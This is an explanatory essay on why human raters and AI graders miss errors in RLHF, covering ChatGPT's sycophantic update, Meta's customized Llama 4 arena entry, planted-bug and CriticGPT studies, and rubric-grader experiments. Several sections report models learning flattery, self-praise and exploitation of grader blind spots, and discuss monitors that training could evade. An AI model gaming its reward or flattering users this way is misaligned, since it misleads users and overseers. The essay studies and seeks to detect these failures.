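Employees describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. In a New York Times investigation carried by Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four of them say users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Three say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts may describe different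 people or stages of testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that management approved the release to prioritize engagement.

Gold questions could not have screened these raters in the usual way, because a thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, and people are seldom wrong about that. But OpenAI could have tested the model with similar questions. For example, a tester could describe a reckless plan and compare the reply with an expert's list of objections an honest adviser would raise. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

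The A/B test suggested that users liked the update, so agreement among them would have been misleading. The useful disagreement was between users and expert testers. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on judgments like the testers', even when the A/B results look good.

People probably noticed the problem after the release partly because they saw many flattering replies. A single flattering reply can seem kind, and a person comparing two replies may reasonably prefer it, but someone who gets the same enthusiasm for every idea will start to doubt it.

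### The Llama 4 variant that voters saw

In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the public site where visitors vote on pairs of answers. The score put Meta's model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

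The Llama 4 model that people could download was different from the one Meta had submitted to LMArena. Users noticed that it lacked the submitted version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and changed its rules. The public version scored below several older rivals when LMArena tested it.

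Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had labeled the submitted model "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they could not download. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit", referring to the use of different models for different benchmarks.

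The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. This suggests that Meta had found a style voters liked, but it does not show that voters chose false answers over true ones, since some may have just enjoyed the style.

A developer can also raise its score by testing several finished models and publishing only the best result, which is best-of-n applied to whole models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before the release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, but they also ran a live test. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two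 different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. On the site's scale, a model with that 38-point lead would win about 55% of direct comparisons.

The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction, so luck could explain the difference between the identical copies. That is part of the researchers' argument, because a company can publish its luckiest result. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true level on average, and real differences between variants would add to the gain. The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide, since one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another reports about 50 points from 20. Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' final scores, so their work does not show how much selection contributed to the score of 1417.

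In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on different amounts of data from the site. With none of that data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on a test made up of prompts like the site's. When the data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Learning what people on a site ask for and like can therefore improve a model there without improving it much elsewhere.

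LMArena's voters write their own prompts, so each pair of answers usually gets only one vote, and an agreement check has nothing to compare it with. Having several people judge the same pair would reduce the effect of individual whims but not of a shared taste for long, cheerful answers. Gold questions that paired a short correct answer with a long, emoji-filled wrong one could have measured how far style misled voters. They could not have revealed that Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released, because that required comparing the two models.

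### Which failures come to light

These cases show that models can learn to do what raters reward even when their developers don't want it. They don't show how often this happens, because less obvious cases can go unnoticed. Summaries that beat human writers 96% of the time look suspicious, and people notice when a chatbot praises everything or fills its answers with emojis. An answer that leaves out one contradicting sentence from a long article doesn't attract the same attention.

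Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people notice half of all conspicuous failures but only one in a hundred subtle ones. Three known conspicuous failures would then suggest that there are about six conspicuous failures in total. If there were also 60 subtle failures, there would still be a 55% chance that nobody had noticed any of them. The true number of subtle failures could just as well be zero.

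Selective reporting can also make the problem look more common than it is. Researchers and journalists describe the runs that went wrong, while thousands of uneventful ones may go unreported. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these four cases without knowing how many models trained on human approval turned out well.

To estimate that rate, a developer would have to have experts check a random sample of approved outputs without a time limit. Among these cases, Ziegler and colleagues' accuracy check of 30 summaries per dataset comes closest. A sample that small can reveal a common fault, but about three times out of four it would miss one that occurs in 1% of outputs.

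## Trials of checks built for outputs that adapt

An expert who audits approved outputs can count only the errors they find. A developer can avoid this problem by planting errors in the outputs and counting how many the raters catch.

### Errors planted in the model's current work

A fixed set of gold questions is useful only while the model keeps producing similar outputs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made new test items from ChatGPT's own answers, mainly to train AI models that criticize code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in someone else's code. These explanations served as the answer key. Contractors also had access to an AI critic and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did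 not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the researchers.

Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They came from the same pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, but they still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI critics did, including an ordinary version of ChatGPT instructed to review code. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard.

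Haste probably doesn't explain errors missed in a fifty-minute review, so this is good evidence that experienced raters can overlook serious faults while doing the job properly. OpenAI would have to compare several reviews of each program to find out whether different reviewers missed the same bugs.

The researchers also had a set of bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average. But the natural set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, so it left out the errors that raters miss, which matter most here.

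Planted errors can help estimate how many genuine errors raters miss. Suppose raters find 40 of 100 planted errors and 20 genuine errors in the same answers. If they find genuine errors at the same rate as planted ones, the answers contained 50 genuine errors and the raters missed 30. If they find genuine errors only half as often, there were 100 and they missed 80. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the model's own, and McAleese and colleagues say that the errors they planted were quite different.

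This kind of test can reveal errors that people overlook but would understand. For example, someone can delete the contradicting sentence from a sound answer about a magazine article even if they would never notice it was missing. The test cannot reveal errors that nobody thinks of planting, a limit it shares with the programmatic gold of 2011. At fifty minutes per review, testing raters on 100 planted bugs takes more than 80 hours, not counting the time to write the bugs, and the detection rate still has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

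If raters get better at catching the planted kinds of error, they will approve those kinds less often, and training will favor the remaining kinds. The people who plant errors therefore have to keep changing them. OpenAI's contractors faced a similar problem when researchers twice replaced the critic the contractors were trying to fool.

### New ratings in every round

Planted errors test the raters. Collecting new ratings on the current policy's answers fixes a problem in the reward model, which was trained on answers unlike the ones it now scores.

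*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic's researchers measured this weakness without buying new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other to score the policies independently. The two scores agreed at first, but later the second reward model gave lower scores than the first. The researchers warn that the test is inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. If raters like polished wrong answers, both halves of the data contain that preference, and both scores can rise together.

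To address this, they retrained the reward models and policies about once a week, each time adding crowdworkers' comparisons of the latest policies' answers to the old data. Because training tends to make a model's answers less varied, they collected ratings on several versions of the model at once.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a controlled test of two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One learned only from comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from about 15,000 comparisons each of answers from early models, answers chosen by best-of-n, and answers from policies trained in previous rounds. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which shows that the gain did not come just from having more data.

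The final reward model predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices between early models' answers, 70% of those between best-of-n answers and 67% of those between later policies' answers. Anthropic takes the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. These figures don't measure whether the crowdworkers' choices were correct.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reports a simulation in which three rounds of new comparisons produced a better policy than training once on a fixed set. The rater was itself a preference model, so the result shows that fresh data help a policy earn higher ratings, whether or not those ratings are right.

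Some mistakes in Anthropic's data came from the question crowdworkers were asked, so new rounds with the same question would have repeated them. At an early stage, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful behavior were told to pick the *more* harmful of two answers. The policy could learn what to avoid from these choices, but it saw few examples of a thoughtful refusal. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the researchers planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer instead.

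At three minutes per comparison, 30,000 new ratings would take 1,500 hours, and the developer has to buy more whenever the policy changes substantially. New ratings do expose outputs that fool only the reward model, but they miss outputs that also fool the raters.

### Paying for time, knowledge and discoveries

Raters may catch more if they have more time or know more about the subject. OpenAI's reviewers had plenty of both by the standards of rating work, but the experiment had no comparison group with less time or knowledge, so it does not show how much their fifty minutes helped. The reasons McAleese and colleagues give suggest that a buyer should ask for fuller reviews and match each program to a reviewer who knows the library it uses.

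Reviewing a whole training set this way would be expensive. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 judgments. Reviewing that many answers at fifty minutes each would take about 7,100 hours. At the $50 an hour that one Project Lily reviewer reported, a single review of each answer would cost about $355,000 in total.

A buyer could instead pay a bonus for each planted error that a rater finds. In the earlier example of raters who earned $1 per answer, looking for omissions took two extra minutes, which would be worth $2 to someone working at the faster rate. If a share $q$ of the answers contains a planted omission, and a careful check finds it with probability $d$, the bonus $B$ has to satisfy

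$$q\,d\,B \ge \$2$$

If omissions are planted in 5% of answers and a careful check finds 80% of them, the bonus has to be at least $50. If they are planted in 20% of answers, $12.50 is enough. Either way, the average cost is $2 per answer, the same as paying for the extra minutes directly, but the money goes only to raters who check carefully. The scheme also has to penalize false reports, or raters will earn the most by objecting to everything.

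This is a calculation, not a trial result. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for each correctly marked face lowered quality, perhaps because workers could not count on getting it. A rare $50 payment is even less certain.

With more time, expertise or bonuses, raters would catch errors that they can find but currently have no reason to look for. A model trained on the better ratings would still be rewarded for errors that take longer to find than the new time limit allows, or that fall outside the reviewer's field. With bonuses, it would also be rewarded for any kind of error the buyer does not plant.

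### Raters with an AI critic

OpenAI ran its experiment mainly to see whether an AI critic could make up for what raters miss. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer, and comments on what is wrong with them. OpenAI trained it with ordinary RLHF, except that contractors ranked critiques instead of answers.

Planted bugs made the rankings of critiques more reliable. OpenAI explains in its summary of the project that the person who inserted a bug also compared the critiques, so they could easily tell which ones had caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did so much worse in automated tests that McAleese and colleagues report no human evaluation of them.

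Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. But the critics also invented problems and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false alarms. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

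$$\text{reward model score} + c \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

where a larger $c$ favors longer critiques. This is a form of best-of-n, and the score comes from a model of what contractors like, so a persuasive but false criticism could benefit from it.

The most promising results came from people working with AI critics. Contractors received a critique in advance and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone, but more than people alone.

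Contractors often deleted the critic's comments, which suggests that they did not accept everything it wrote. But they rarely added their own, so some may have stopped searching once they had a list. This could matter when several people review the same answer. If three unaided raters each have an independent 30% chance of catching an error, at least one of them will catch it 66% of the time. If all three instead rely completely on the same critique, which mentions the error 60% of the time, each rater's chance of catching it doubles, but the group's chance falls to 60%. Such over-reliance is plausible, since people in an earlier experiment often accepted an AI partner's wrong statements.

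CriticGPT also helped find errors in old ratings. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

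The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% applies to flawless answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, the downgrades would amount to 6% of the total, no more than a second rater found without help. The critic would still have saved reviewers three-quarters of the work. To separate the critic's skill at choosing answers from its influence on the reviewer, the researchers could have had other people review the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

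OpenAI did not test whether better reviews produce a better model after training. McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to run separate rounds of rating and training with and without the critic. They acknowledge that critics may introduce their own consistent biases, which could make the trained model worse. The Decoder reported that OpenAI still planned to use such critics in its rating work, because ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming too subtle for trainers to spot. Much stronger models now write both the code and the critiques, so the detection rates from 2024 are a poor guide to current ones.

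A critic should be most useful for errors that people can confirm once someone points them out, like the inconsistencies an AI model found in supposedly consistent summaries. Running it costs little compared with a reviewer's time, but someone has to check its false alarms. Training a policy on the assisted ratings would reward errors that both the critic and the rater miss. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the experiment started from the same checkpoint, so they may well have shared some blind spots. A critic from another developer might have different ones.

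### Ratings that change when the item does not

All the changes so far assume that a rater has a judgment to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute this for many questions that matter in training AI models. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, or formed them on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They propose repeating some items, rewording others, changing the order of the answers, and checking whether a rater takes consistent positions on related items.

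They tried the first two tests on existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with AI models, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave an exchange of "Hello" and a friendly greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these the rater had no real opinion, and that in 14 the rater had made one up on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Because the counts cover only inconsistent cases, they don't measure how common missing opinions are among ratings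 in general.

The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, which is a large difference. But the test used only three pairs, and some raters may have seen a real distinction between the wordings.

Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. However, part of the difference may come from the scale, because a person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and also gives the highest possible harm scores. The reversed verdicts are also not necessarily more accurate,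 and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

They also considered whether inattention could explain the results, but reported that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and answered unambiguous items consistently. This supports the complaint that attention checks miss important faults, although an erratic rating is not the same as a shared error.

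Annotators who share an error can easily pass these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, as will someone who always prefers the more polished answer. The buyer could catch the second person with a different rewording test, by presenting the same false claim in plain and in polished language and checking whether approval changes, as in the experiments that varied an answer's tone.

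Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the labeling bill. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest small subsets like this to answer the objection that testing costs too much, but say nobody knows how large a subset has to be. If a developer kept only the stable ratings, a policy could still learn to exploit stable mistakes, and might do so more easily because the data would contain less noise.

### An audit for strained raters

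Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for the strain-related bias they describe, but have no results yet. Agreement checks and new labels from the same raters could both miss a bias that the raters share, so the audit looks for changes over time, such as drift within a work session or shifts by many raters at once after a rise in distressing prompts.

Only a developer with detailed rater records could run that part, but outsiders could look for traces in the finished models. The proposed test uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects, and cases on the border between emotional support and refusal. Software would measure how early and how often a model validates the user's feelings, and how soon it moves on to practical help. If strained raters had rewarded immediate validation, that validation should be most pronounced in replies to distressed users, whereas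 general training for a pleasant tone should make replies warmer on every subject.

The pilot would compare three stages of one openly available model, Tulu 3: after training on examples, after preference training, and after training on verifiable rewards. It would be cheap, requiring 3,000 responses at five per prompt. But the AI model GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the preference training, so the pilot cannot show how raters under strain affect a model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it only as a test of their measurements. A direct test of their hypothesis would check whether raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing content. That requires rater records that companies keep private, and an experiment that deliberately put raters under stress would need an ethics review.

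The audit could reveal a bias that varies with working conditions, but it would have trouble detecting one that raters have from the start. If a developer then penalized the phrases the software counts, a policy could learn to express the same unconditional validation in other words.

### A hidden test for users

Paid raters also judge many questions they would never have asked. Users know more about their own questions, but they have no reason to choose carefully when a chatbot shows them two answers, and the developer cannot insert gold questions into their conversations. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from models of unequal quality. A user who reads them should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while one who clicks at random should choose each about half the time.

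Their formula for an inattentive rater gives the number of times each user should choose the stronger model. If attentive people prefer that model in 74% of comparisons ($\mu = 0.74$), a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 would choose it about 37 times out of 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times. An expectation-maximization procedure, the general method also used for Dawid and Skene's error tables, estimates each user's attentiveness from their actual choices. The developer can then discard the data from users with the lowest estimates.

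The data in the main experiments came from 400 simulated users. Each either chose as a reward model would or clicked at random, in proportions set by the user's attentiveness. Cai and Li then trained a model on the choices and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained one:

| How often attentive users prefer the first model | All users | Users ranked by estimated attentiveness | Users ranked by true attentiveness |
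|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the models differed and had no effect when they were the same, as the formula implies. Real users may behave less consistently, for instance by reading short answers carefully and skimming long ones. Cai and Li leave this complication for later work.

This is a sophisticated check for careless workers, but it has the familiar weakness. If most users prefer a flattering model to an honest one, and the developer treats the popular choice as the better one, a user who sees through the flattery will look inattentive, and their choices may be filtered out of the data. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate $\mu$, which could expose the problem if the experts and the users favored different models. The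 method saves the cost of hiring raters, but some users will receive a worse answer than the developer could have given them. Training a policy on the filtered choices would involve less random noise but would reward flattery just as much.

### Rubrics and automatic graders

A developer can also replace most human judgments with those of an AI grader that follows a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. The rubric makes the grader look for particular faults, and the grader doesn't get tired or rush. Developers use this method for tasks such as medical advice and creative writing, where no program can verify the answer.

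In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave such a grader a blind spot to test what would happen. One AI judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature. The feature was certain words, a phrase that blessed the reader, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The bonus was large because the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

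They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on the combined score, once for each feature on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stagnated or fell:

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Training step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
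| Following instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means good answers had it more often. Within each set of tasks, the model started exploiting a feature sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers. Training on good answers probably also reinforced the features that came with them. If this holds more generally, models may learn to exploit polish early, because it often accompanies quality. Six runs with one small model are limited evidence, though the pattern persisted when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

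In the two remaining runs, which gave the bonus for blessings in the instruction tasks and for the special format in the health tasks, the model never began to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced those features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them. This fits the earlier point that training has little to amplify when a model almost never makes a particular error.

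The models also lost some ability through exploitation. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the starting model scored 42.8, and normal rubric training raised this to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by another AI model, some of the affected models showed little decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that this second grader may give higher scores to the same habits, in which case adding it as a safeguard would help less than a developer might expect.

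The experiment does not show how often ordinary graders have flaws a policy can exploit, because the researchers built this flaw into the grader. Their "clean" score also came from an AI model with its own biases. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier rubric-trained systems in which models learned to flatter, praise themselves or write at excessive length, even though no one had planted a bonus for doing so.

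The researchers also built an AI agent to detect when exploitation begins. The agent receives the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics from a training run, but not the hidden bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a habit that has spread, and narrows down when it started. The best version found all six cases, and its estimates missed the researchers' range of plausible starting points by a total of 11 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted flaw, and because all six contained exploitation, the comparison does not measure false alarms.

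Such an agent could reveal habits that spread during training, including ones that raters or graders like, because it does not need to know in advance which habit to look for. It would have more trouble with errors that leave no common pattern, such as a different omitted fact in every answer. For now it only reports problems, and a developer must decide how to change the reward. If the developer used its reports as a penalty during training, training would favor habits that the agent does not recognize.
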